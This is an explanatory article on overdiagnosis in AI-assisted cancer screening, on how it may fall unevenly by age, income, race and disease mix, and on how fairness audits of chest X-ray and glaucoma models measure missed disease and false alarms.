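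Studies of stored scans can't measure how much overdiagnosis an AI system would add. If the AI flags a harmless cancer that no doctor ever found, there is no biopsy to confirm it, so the researchers count the flag as a false positive. The recorded tumour types can also mislead, because a cancer may have changed between the scan and the diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with AI and found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, of which 215 were high-risk, but doctors diagnosed many of these months or years after the scan. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human*, which has the same difficulty, notes that a biopsy at the time of the original scan might have found a smaller or non-invasive cancer, and that in some cases there might have been no cancer yet.

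The second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), added arbitration, in which a pair of readers decides whether to recall a woman when the first two readings disagree (or, at some centres, whenever either reading is suspicious). Before arbitration, a human reader paired with AI flagged 32% of the later interval cancers, while two human readers flagged 15%. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6%. The overall detection rates, 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000, did not differ significantly. The arbitrators had overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location, the AI had marked the wrong place.

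The same software could therefore add many diagnoses in one programme and almost none in another, depending on how radiologists respond to its flags. An auditor should evaluate the whole reading process and not assume that MASAI's results will apply to a programme with different rules.

### A checklist for trials of AI screening

An auditor who reads a trial like MASAI should look for four kinds of evidence.

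- Grade and stage of the extra cancers. Ask for the screen-detected and interval cancers in each arm by grade, size and subtype, and add them together. If there are more aggressive cancers at screening and correspondingly fewer later, AI is probably finding them early. Check low-grade invasive cancers as well as low-grade DCIS.

- Later screening rounds. The first round with a more sensitive method clears a backlog of cancers that the old method had missed, which Lång and colleagues call a prevalence effect. If each arm keeps its own reading method, early detection alone should produce little or no surplus in later rounds, because the AI arm's next cancers have partly been found already. A surplus that returns in every round points to overdiagnosis. Find out how radiologists read the control arm's later mammograms. If they switch to AI, the surplus will shrink even if AI overdiagnoses heavily,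 just as screening the control group hides overdiagnosis in a mammography trial. This may soon be a practical problem in Sweden, where many regions have begun to adopt AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

- Advanced-stage incidence. Count the advanced cancers per woman in the trial, including those found between screens and in later rounds. Do not rely on the share of cancers that are advanced, because harmless extra cancers lower it. At screening in MASAI, 22% of the cancers in the AI arm were stage 2 or higher, compared with 29% in the control arm, but the actual numbers were almost the same (73 and 76).

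- Deaths from breast cancer. Count these per woman in the trial too, since overdiagnosis inflates survival rates. Even a trial as large as MASAI is probably too small to settle the matter. Suppose that 36 of the 355 women with cancer in the control arm die of it within ten years, and that AI would prevent one in five of those deaths. The AI arm would have about seven fewer deaths, but chance alone could produce a difference of 15. Researchers would need to combine several trials, or follow whole countries as they adopt AI at different times.

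## Why overdiagnosis can fall unevenly across groups

A trial like MASAI gives an average for everyone screened, which can hide large differences between groups. For example, if 15% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed overall, the share might be 8% among women in their fifties and 25% among women in their seventies. To find out which groups are harmed, an auditor has to check several causes separately, because a group can be exposed to one cause but protected from another. Most of the evidence comes from screening without AI.

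### Age and other illnesses

Competing mortality puts older people, and people of any age with a serious illness such as heart failure, at greater risk of overdiagnosis, because they are more likely to die of something else before the detected disease would harm them. The clearest figures come from CAP, the British trial of prostate screening that Brentnall and colleagues reanalysed. CAP randomly assigned whole general practices. Between 2001 and 2007, about 196,000 men at one set of practices were invited to a single PSA blood test, and about 219,000 men at the other practices were not.

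After five years, the excess of diagnoses in the invited group equalled about 80% of the cancers found at the screen. It had fallen to about 40% after ten years and 11.7% after fifteen. This compensatory drop shows roughly how long the cancers would have stayed hidden. Brentnall and colleagues combined it with English death rates to work out how many men of each age would die of something else first:

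| Age at screening | Chance of dying within 15 years | Chance that a cancer found by screening would otherwise have stayed undiagnosed for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 16% |
| 59 | 20% | 20% |
| 64 | 30% | 24% |
| 70 | 49% | 32% |
| 80 | 89% | 58% |

If nobody died of other causes, the last column would be 11.7% at every age. Deaths from other causes therefore add about 4 percentage points at age 50 and 46 at age 80.

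The steep rise with age is more reliable than any single row. The starting figure of 11.7% is very uncertain, and changing it would shift the whole column. Brentnall and colleagues also assumed that cancers stay hidden equally long in younger and older men. Some other analyses suggest a shorter hidden period in younger men, which would widen the age gap. A model prepared for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, put overdiagnosis from one test at 28% for men of 50 and 82% for men of 70. Brentnall and colleagues consider those figures far too high, but both analyses show overdiagnosis rising with age.

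By 2018, a large European trial had found no reduction in prostate cancer deaths among men screened at 70 to 74, although the confidence interval was wide enough to allow for a modest benefit. That year, doctors in Britain nevertheless gave PSA tests to men in their seventies at three times the rate of men in their fifties.

In *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2026) studied breast screening using SimDCIS, a computer model of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). They simulated the lives of 100,000 women twice, once with screening and once without, and kept everything else identical. This let them count the women who were diagnosed in only one of the two versions, which is impossible in real life because nobody can observe the same woman's life both with and without screening.

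In the simulated group, 2.4% of all diagnosed DCIS was overdiagnosed after a single screen at age 50, compared with 15.4% after a single screen at 74. Poelhekken and colleagues describe this as up to seven times as much, though their published figures give a ratio of 6.4. The number overdiagnosed per 100,000 women screened rose only threefold, from 38 to 112. The percentages can't be compared with the ones from CAP, because their denominator includes DCIS that doctors found later or that had already become invasive.

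The levels depend on guesses about how DCIS behaves when untreated, because doctors almost always treat it. For example, the model assumes that 5% of cases disappear each year. An earlier study that Poelhekken and colleagues cite gave much higher levels for high-grade DCIS, at 21–29% for women aged 50 to 60 and 50–66% for women aged 60 to 75. Those levels also rise with age.

An auditor who uses short follow-up could miss the age difference. In SimDCIS, the gap in overdiagnosis between women screened at 50 and at 74 was 13 percentage points with 25 years of follow-up, but only 2.5 with two years. The gap is smaller at two years because much of the DCIS that was found early still looks like overdiagnosis at any age, and most of the older women who will die of something else are still alive.

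Accuracy figures won't reveal differences in overdiagnosis that arise because some groups are more likely to die of other causes. A detector that is equally accurate on scans of 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds will still overdiagnose a far larger share of the 80-year-olds with cancer. Death records will show the difference, because more of the older or sicker patients with screen-detected cancer will die of something else within ten or fifteen years. An auditor who can't wait that long can use life tables, as Brentnall and colleagues did.

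### More testing of richer people

People with good insurance and high incomes tend to have more tests, which gives them more chances to be overdiagnosed. In 2017 Gilbert Welch and Elliott Fisher compared rich and poor American counties in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Boston radio station WBUR (2017) described their analysis as a challenge to the idea that well-insured people, who are screened more regularly, are less likely to die of cancer.

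Welch and Fisher used SEER, a large set of American cancer registries, to study breast cancer, prostate cancer, thyroid cancer and melanoma. According to Pharmacy Times' *Rate of Cancer Diagnoses Higher Among More Affluent Communities*, they chose these four because the number of diagnoses depends on how hard doctors look. HealthDay reports that counties with a median income above $75,000 had far higher diagnosis rates for the four cancers than counties below $40,000, but a similar combined death rate.

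Overdiagnosis is the simplest explanation, but better treatment could account for part of the pattern. Suppose a rich county has 300 cancer diagnoses per 100,000 people, a poor county has 200, and both have 40 cancer deaths per 100,000. If treatment is equally good in both, the 100 extra diagnoses are probably mostly overdiagnosis. But perhaps the rich county has 240 harmful cancers and one in six of those patients dies, while the poor county has 200 and one in five dies. Both would have 40 deaths, and only 60 of the extra diagnoses would be overdiagnosis. The rich county could have more harmful cancers because some risk factors are more common among richer people. For example, richer women tend to have children later, which raises the risk of breast cancer.

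County averages also describe places, not individual patients. In the Korean thyroid figures, where people were grouped by income, the pattern was the same, with richer people getting more scans and more diagnoses.

Poorer people have fewer tests but also die younger on average, so a cancer found in a poorer person may be more likely to be an overdiagnosis. Conversely, Brentnall and colleagues note that British men who now have PSA tests are probably a little healthier than average for their age. Which group is worse off can therefore depend on whether overdiagnosis is measured per resident or per diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, two districts have 10,000 residents each. In the richer one, 8,000 people are screened and 80 are diagnosed with cancer, of whom 16 (20%) are overdiagnosed. In the poorer one, 3,000 are screened and 30 are diagnosed, of whom 9 (30%) are overdiagnosed. The richer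 district has more overdiagnosed residents, but a diagnosis in the poorer district is more likely to be an overdiagnosis. An auditor should report both rates.

To detect uneven testing, the auditor needs the number of scans per person, diagnoses, and deaths in each group. If one group has more scans and more early-stage diagnoses than another but no fewer deaths, that would suggest overdiagnosis.

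### Melanoma in Black and White Americans

The best-known comparison by race is for melanoma. Adewole Adamson led a study of American registry data from 1975 to 2014. Diagnoses rose about fourfold among White women and sixfold among White men, according to Dermsquared's *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Seen in White Men, Women* (2022), and much less among Black Americans. The Hospitalist reports that skin screening became more common among White patients over recent decades but stayed about the same among Black patients.

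Some of the rise could reflect a real increase in dangerous melanoma that better treatment had kept from causing more deaths. To allow for this, Adamson and colleagues used the trend in melanoma deaths among Black Americans to estimate how much treatment had improved. In an invented example, deaths among Black patients fall by a third, only because of better treatment, while deaths among White patients stay level. Without better treatment, those deaths among White patients would have risen by half, so dangerous melanoma must have become 1.5 times as common. If diagnoses became four times as common, the remaining 2.5 out of 4, or about 63%, would be overdiagnosis.

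Adamson and colleagues estimated that about 60% of melanomas in White Americans were overdiagnosed, using Black Americans as the standard for comparison. Adamson told Dermatology Times, in *Melanoma Overdiagnosis Rising Among White Patients*, that this choice was a limitation. Melanoma in Black patients more often appears on the palms, soles or nails, where sunlight is not the main cause, so treatment may not have improved at the same rate for both groups. If new treatments reached White patients sooner, dangerous melanoma rose more than they estimated, and the true overdiagnosed share is below 60%.

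*Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA* (2024) uses a different method, based on changes in the lifetime risk of a diagnosis, and gives a similar answer. It estimates that 49.7% of melanomas in White men and 64.6% in White women were overdiagnosed in 2018, or about 83,000 people. For melanoma in situ, which has not grown below the top layer of skin, the shares were 89.4% in men and 85.4% in women. A review of 28 studies, cited in *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands*, found estimates from 29% to 60%. The amount of overdiagnosis is uncertain, but only a very large error would eliminate the difference between White and Black Americans.

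That difference may not last. *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* (Dhaliwal, Greene et al., 2024) reports that diagnoses of melanoma in situ have also risen sharply in other racial and ethnic groups, possibly because doctors are looking harder for it.

Fairness audits usually look for groups that a system neglects. In melanoma and thyroid cancer, overdiagnosis has mostly harmed people who get plenty of medical attention, so an auditor who checks only disadvantaged groups could miss it. A lack of screening protects many Black Americans from overdiagnosis, but it may also mean that doctors find their dangerous melanomas late. Correcting both problems would then mean diagnosing fewer harmless cancers in people who get plenty of medical attention and finding dangerous ones earlier in people who are rarely screened.

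### Different mixes of slow and fast disease

Groups with more slow-growing disease are more exposed to overdiagnosis, even if they have the same number of cancers and the same life expectancy as other groups. Screening is also more likely to catch slow-growing disease, which stays detectable for longer. In the United States, Black women with breast cancer have the aggressive triple-negative type more often than White women do. All else being equal, screening would overdiagnose a smaller share of Black women's cancers, and each missed cancer would be more dangerous.

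People who have never been screened may also have slow-growing disease that has accumulated undetected. In Ryser and colleagues' model, non-progressive cancers made up a larger share of the cancers found at the first screen than of those found at the last. Extending screening to a previously excluded group should therefore cause more overdiagnosis of this kind in the first round than in later ones. The first round will also find dangerous cancers that nobody had looked for, so the extra overdiagnosis is not a reason to leave the group out.

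An auditor can look for a difference in mix by comparing the grade and subtype of each group's cancers, including interval cancers, which appear between screens and should be more common in a group with faster disease. But grade explains only part of the risk. In a simulated programme that screened women every two years from age 50 to 74, Poelhekken and colleagues estimated that 23.6% of the lowest-grade DCIS was overdiagnosed, compared with 17.5% of the highest-grade DCIS. That gap of about 6 percentage points is less than half the gap they found between first screens at 50 and 74. Two groups with identical grades could therefore still have very different amounts of overdiagnosis if one is much older.

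Slow disease can also lead to overdiagnosis in young people, even though they are unlikely to die of something else first. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* cites a study of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with a particular kind of thin melanoma. None died of it within seven years, which the article treats as direct evidence of overdiagnosis in many such patients. The evidence is weaker than that, because doctors normally remove these melanomas, which may have cured some of the patients, and because a 40-year-old could still die of melanoma after seven years.

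### Labels that differ between groups

Doctors may diagnose a disease more readily in a group they expect to have it, even when the tissue or symptoms are the same as in other patients. A pathologist who knows that melanoma is much more common in White patients might reasonably lean towards that diagnosis when a White patient's mole is borderline. Over thousands of patients, this would add diagnoses in White patients even if their borderline moles were no more dangerous than anyone else's.

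There is good evidence that labels can drift, but less evidence that they drift differently by group. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* lists pathologists' lower diagnostic thresholds among the reasons for the rise in melanoma diagnoses, but doesn't break down the effect by race or income. Lower thresholds would probably affect White patients most because they have more biopsies, even if pathologists applied the same threshold to everyone's slides.

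A detector can learn pathologists' tendency to overdiagnose one group more than another if it can tell the groups apart, which is easy when photographs show skin colour. Suppose pathologists call 30% of borderline moles melanoma in one group and 20% in the other, although the moles are equally dangerous. A detector trained on those diagnoses will learn to score the first group's moles higher. If the auditor then tests it against the same pathologists' diagnoses, the extra flags will count as correct.

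A better test is to have a panel reread the same slides without any information about the patients. If the panel rejects more of the original cancer diagnoses in one group than in the other, the labels were probably uneven. The test would show a difference in labelling, but not the total amount of overdiagnosis.

AI models can produce uneven diagnoses as well as learn them from their training data. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes tests of three Chinese language models on written cases in which only the patient's background changed. In the most extreme result, for a case of anxiety or panic attacks, the Qwen model's top three diagnoses included the one experts preferred in 98.3% of versions with a less educated patient, but only 30.8% of versions with a highly educated one. Since the experts thought the diagnosis was right, the gap looks more like underdiagnosis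 of highly educated patients than overdiagnosis of the others. But if a developer used the model's answers to label medical records, a detector trained on those records would learn the same difference.

### Higher scores at a shared threshold

A detector may give higher scores to one group's scans. If the same threshold applies to everyone, that group gets more flags, more biopsies and more chances for a doctor to find harmless disease.

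Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, tested this on 4,855 women who had three-dimensional mammograms at Duke University Medical Center between 2016 and 2019. They chose similar numbers of White, Black and Asian women, and somewhat fewer Hispanic women. They ran a commercial detector on the mammograms, using the manufacturer's thresholds. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood of False-Positive* identifies the detector as ProFound AI 3.0. Radiologists had found nothing suspicious, and none of the women was diagnosed with breast cancer or precancerous changes in the next two years, so the researchers counted every flag from the detector as a false positive.

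The odds of being flagged for current cancer were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women (interval 1.2 to 1.8), and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, the odds were 1.9 times as high at ages 71 to 80 and 0.6 times as high at ages 41 to 50. An odds ratio of 1.5 means less than a 50% increase in flags. For example, if the detector flagged 10% of White women, it would flag about 14% of otherwise similar Black women.

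The software also estimated each woman's risk of developing cancer within a year. The odds of a high-risk result were 3.5 times as high for women aged 61 to 70 as for those aged 51 to 60, and 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for those with fatty breasts. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so some of the higher scores in older women may reflect a real difference in risk. Even a detector whose scores matched the true risk would tend to flag more healthy people in a higher-risk group.

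RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) shows a false alarm caused by calcium deposits in blood vessels. The detector marked the deposits as suspicious in a 59-year-old Black woman and gave her mammogram a score of 96. These deposits are common in older women and are not a sign of breast cancer. A single case can't explain the difference between groups, but an auditor could check whether the detector makes this mistake more often in some groups than in others.

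Nguyen and colleagues measured false positives, not overdiagnosis. They excluded every woman with a cancer diagnosis, so the study included no one with an overdiagnosed cancer. A few of the flagged women might have had a harmless cancer that nobody had found, but the researchers could not tell. The extra flags for older women and Black women would add to overdiagnosis only if they led doctors to find more harmless disease. That is more likely for older women, because a cancer found in an older woman is more likely to be one that would never have harmed her. For Black women, the extra flags might mean only more false alarms.

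Differences in equipment can also make overdiagnosis uneven. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that one detector performed considerably worse on Philips machines than on Siemens or GE machines, even when the researchers set a separate threshold for each type. If a city's poorer hospitals use different machines from its richer ones, a single threshold could produce different results for their patients, even though the software has no information about income. An auditor can check for this by comparing the scores of cancer-free people by machine as well as by group.

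### Language models that recommend tests

Some AI systems influence who gets a scan. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each rewritten with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients labelled high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for patients labelled low- or middle-income.

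*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, gives an idea of the effect's size. The models chose between four levels of testing, from none (0) to advanced imaging (3). In the model with the largest reported difference, the high-income label raised the average level by 0.22, or 7.4%. Only four of the nine models recommended significantly different levels of testing for any group. The researchers ran these models in September 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

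The 2025 study also found biases in the opposite direction, with the models more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the instructions given to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced the bias in 67% of cases.

Later studies by overlapping teams did not find that models consistently recommended more scans for richer patients. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, asked ten models whether patients in 100 stomach and bowel cases needed further tests or an endoscopy. The main differences they reported between patient groups were in mental health referrals. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for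 dizziness*, tested twelve models on 100 cases and found that labeling a patient as low-income raised recommendations for brain scans by 4 percentage points (interval 2.1 to 5.8). The models' recommendations varied less when the cases gave clearer diagnostic information.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a language model will favour the rich, or that a result for dizziness will apply to chest pain. The auditor can easily repeat the test by taking the hospital's own typical cases, changing only the patient's background, and counting how often the model recommends a scan for each one.

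These studies measured recommendations for extra tests in invented cases, not overdiagnosis. An extra scan can lead to overdiagnosis if it reveals a harmless tumour unrelated to the patient's symptoms. But the patients in these cases had symptoms, so the scan might also have shown their cause.

### How far the evidence on AI goes

None of these AI studies measured how much overdiagnosis a system caused in each group. The argument that AI will cause more overdiagnosis in some groups than in others combines two separate findings. Overdiagnosis was already uneven without AI, and the output of some AI systems varies between groups.

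The inference that overdiagnosis falls unevenly is strongest for age, because older people are more likely to die of something else before a slow cancer harms them, whether a clinician or an AI finds it. The inference is weaker for race and income, where the result would depend on the programme. A detector could increase overdiagnosis among well-insured people because they have more scans, or among a poorer group because it gives their scans higher scores and they have more of other life-threatening illnesses.

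MASAI could provide some direct evidence on age because it included women from 40 to 80. The researchers could count the extra cancers in the AI arm in each age band, then see how much of the excess remains after long follow-up. But the total surplus was already too uncertain to divide precisely by age, so a reliable answer would probably require several trials to pool their data. Those trials would also need to record ethnicity to allow comparisons between ethnic groups.

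## What fairness audits of medical AI measure now

Many published fairness audits of medical AI use chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections that include patients' age and sex, and sometimes their race. Most of these audits focus on missed disease. Some also report a figure for "overdiagnosis", but they use the word to mean false alarms.

### The audit that set the pattern

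For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on each of three American collections of X-rays, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). Software had already extracted the diseases mentioned in each radiologist's report. Images whose reports mentioned none were labeled "no finding", and the models learned to predict that label along with the diseases.

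The usual names for the errors are reversed because "no finding" means healthy. A false positive for "no finding" is a sick person whom the model classifies as healthy.

| Name in the audit | Statistical definition | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate | False-positive rate of "no finding" | Of the patients with a disease in their report, the share the model calls healthy |
| Overdiagnosis rate | False-negative rate of "no finding" | Of the patients with no disease in their report, the share the model does not call healthy |

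Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have some disease, and a model labels 120 of them healthy. Its underdiagnosis rate is 20%. If it also labels 100 of the 400 healthy patients ill, its overdiagnosis rate is 25%. These are the false-negative and false-positive rates for detecting any disease. Mistaking pneumonia for a collapsed lung counts as neither error, because the model still labels the patient ill.

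In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The Stanford and combined data, analysed only by age and sex, also showed more missed disease in women and younger people. In the NIH data, the models missed disease more often in men and people over 80, but few patients were over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

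The groups with the most missed disease generally had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a model that was merely less accurate for a group would make more of both errors, so they concluded that the models were selectively labeling underserved patients as healthy. This pattern is good evidence against random error as the main cause, but it does not explain why the models did this.

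Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how often patients classified as healthy were in fact ill, and on this measure women and younger people did better. A group can do better on this measure even when the model misses a larger share of its ill patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the model classifies 30 of them as healthy, along with 800 of the 900 who are healthy. Among 1,000 older patients, 600 are ill, and the model classifies 60 of them as healthy, along with 300 of the 400 who are healthy. The model misses 30% of the ill young patients and only 10% of the ill older ones. But a young patient with a clear result has about a 4% chance of being ill, compared with 17% for an older patient, because illness is much rarer among the young. An auditor could report either group as disadvantaged, depending on the measure.

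### How later audits used the definitions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays to study whether models use signs of age, sex and race as shortcuts. They judged fairness by missed disease, which they considered the error "likely to lead to worse patient outcomes for a screening model". The rate of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Training methods that discouraged the shortcuts narrowed the gaps at the original hospital, but often not at others. The results for false alarms are in a supplementary figure. Most overdiagnosis comes from screening, so leaving out errors toward overdiagnosis needs the most justification when the model is used for screening.

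In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. It could look for many findings. For three findings on 666 Stanford X-rays, it was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, but the share of disease it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share the radiologists missed. Black patients make up about 5% of the full Stanford collection. If the test set has the same mix, only about 36 of its images show Black patients, so the size of any race gap is very uncertain. The comparison also covers only missed disease, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists' false alarms were spread more evenly.

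Yang, Liu and colleagues looked at both errors in the Boston data and again found that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. They also tested 48 findings in Spanish X-rays. The largest gap between young and old patients, 100 percentage points, was for a tracheostomy tube, a breathing tube inserted through the neck. Failing to name a tube that anyone at the bedside can see is not really underdiagnosis, so an auditor should check what counts as a finding before drawing strong conclusions from a gap.

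The word "overdiagnosis" is more confusing in an audit of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that can lead to blindness. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used 37,399 eye photographs from a trial of 1,636 people with raised eye pressure. The model missed the most glaucoma in women under 60 and raised the most false alarms in Black patients aged 60 and over.

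Lin and colleagues define overdiagnosis as calling a healthy person sick, and measure it with the false-positive rate. They say this measure concerns people who "would never develop" glaucoma, but it counts flags on eyes that had no glaucoma when the photograph was taken. The trial ran for about 16 years, so some of those eyes presumably developed glaucoma later. A flag on an early photograph might have been a useful warning, but the audit would count it as overdiagnosis. Diagnosing early glaucoma in a 79-year-old who will die before losing any sight is overdiagnosis, but the audit would count it as a true positive.

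### Why the two errors move in opposite directions

Within a single model, groups with more missed disease tend to have fewer false alarms. Comparing models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that those with large gaps between groups in missed disease mostly had large gaps in false alarms too. A simple shift in scores can produce both patterns.

Suppose a detector separates sick from healthy people equally well in groups A and B, but gives everyone in group B slightly lower scores. If both groups have the same threshold, the detector will miss more sick people in group B and raise fewer false alarms there. A bigger shift widens both gaps. In the table below, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, sick people score two points higher than healthy people on average, and the threshold is halfway between group A's two averages.

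| Group B's scores | Sick people missed (A, B) | Healthy people flagged (A, B) | Size of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points lower | 16%, 21% | 16%, 12% | 5 and 4 points |
| 0.5 points lower | 16%, 31% | 16%, 7% | 15 and 9 points |

In each row, the group with more missed disease has fewer false alarms. The two gaps grow together down the last column. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern in some combinations of disease and patient group, which one would expect if a model is also less accurate for some groups.

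*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation. The team built 117 chest X-ray models and checked how well each one ranked images with a finding above images without it. Within the Boston and Stanford hospitals, none of the models ranked images significantly better for one race than for another. But the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap in Boston was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at Stanford it was 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease.

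The evidence is weaker than the counts make it seem. In Boston, the test could have missed a ranking difference of almost 0.08 for a typical model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences by race in missed disease were not significant at either hospital, probably because far fewer X-rays have any given finding than lack it. A shift in scores also can't fully explain the gaps between age groups, since 64 of the 117 models ranked images significantly better for some age groups than for others.

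### Whether a gap means the model is biased

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the 2021 audit could not tell whether a shift in scores came from a biased model or from differences in the data. The groups might differ in make-up (one may be much younger, for example), in how common disease is, or in how accurately doctors had labelled their cases.

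Differences in how common disease is can alone produce the whole pattern. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common on sick patients' X-rays as on healthy patients'. In a group where half the patients are sick, someone with the shadow has a 75% chance of being sick. In a group where a fifth are sick, the chance is 43%. A model that can tell the groups apart, and flags anyone above 50%, will flag the shadow only in the first group. It will miss a larger share of sick people in the second group and falsely flag a smaller share of healthy people there, even though its probabilities are correct for both groups.

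Models can often tell groups apart. For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues predicted patients' age, sex and race from CheXzero's internal representation of their X-rays. The glaucoma results also fit this explanation. The model missed more disease in people under 60, and 2.6% of their photographs showed glaucoma, compared with 9.0% for older people.

Inaccurate labels are harder to deal with. If doctors miss more disease in one group, the reports will record more of its sick patients as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split their images into training and test sets at random, so the test labels would contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a fair model could then show a gap between groups, while an unfair one could show none.

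In an invented example, groups A and B each have 2,000 patients, 400 of them sick, but doctors recorded 100 of the sick patients in group B as healthy. A fair model flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones in both groups. A second model has learned to copy the doctors, so it treats those 100 patients as healthy.

| | Sick patients really missed | Missed, according to the labels | False alarms, according to the labels |
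|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either model | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Group B, fair model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, model that copies the doctors | 31% | 10% | 5% |

An auditor using these labels would approve the second model and report that the fair one "overdiagnoses" group B, because the fair model would flag sick people whom the doctors had missed, and the auditor would count them as false alarms.

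Neither model in this example reproduces the pattern in the 2021 audit, where underserved groups had more missed disease and fewer false alarms. A model could produce that pattern if it learned from the doctors' omissions to lower its scores for the whole group. But a model trained on correct labels could also produce it, as the faint shadow shows. The auditor would need better labels to tell which had happened.

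The labels had another weakness, because software had extracted them from the reports. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own readings, the software scored only 0.76 out of 1 for "no finding". Bernhardt and colleagues claim only that the audit could not establish why the gaps arose, not that the models were fair. They say labeling the images again is the most effective remedy for biased labels. New labels from expert radiologists could correct the doctors' omissions but would still not distinguish Maria's cancer from Helen's.

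According to Lee, writing in The Pathologist, the original researchers agreed with several of these points, including those about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labels, but maintained that developers must address the biases in the datasets before anyone uses such models in a clinic. Their 2021 paper had already argued that if a model misses more Black patients because disease is less common among them, those patients are still worse off. That is a good reason to report the gap whatever its cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, because adjusting a threshold can help with a difference in prevalence but can't correct a wrong label.

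In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues argued that researchers must rule out other differences between groups before attributing a gap to race or sex. Lotfinia and colleagues later compared patients of different races at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view, and the false-positive rate still differed significantly in 88 of the 117 models. Age, hospital and view therefore don't account for most of the race gaps, though differences in labelling or disease stage could.

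### What audits reported in 2026

Some recent audits still break down only missed disease by group. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, take their main fairness measure from the 2021 audit. Removing information about age, sex and race from the numerical summaries their models used narrowed the age gaps in missed disease. Both fairness rates they define concern missed disease, so an auditor would still need to know what happened to false alarms. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, report that training models first on artificial X-rays reduced the gap in missed disease by 19% on average. They also report a measure of how evenly the models ranked patients.

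*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. The researchers lowered a model's thresholds for rare findings on chest X-rays. On a Vietnamese test set, the average share of rare findings missed fell from 47% to 27%, and the share missed in the worst-served age group fell from 63% to 13%. But the number of rare-finding flags rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. The test set had only 56 rare findings in 1,500 X-rays, or about 4 per 100, so at least 35 of those 39 flags must have been false. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and call the choice of threshold a matter of clinical policy. However, they report the extra flags only as a total, so readers can't tell whether one group received most of them.

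Other researchers now consider both missed disease and false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues report both for each group. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026), Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues train models to narrow the gaps between groups in both rates, a goal known as equalised odds. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) mainly compares how well models rank patients in each group, rather than either error rate. Its secondary measure is the share of each group that the models flag, which can't by itself distinguish a group with more disease from one with more false alarms.

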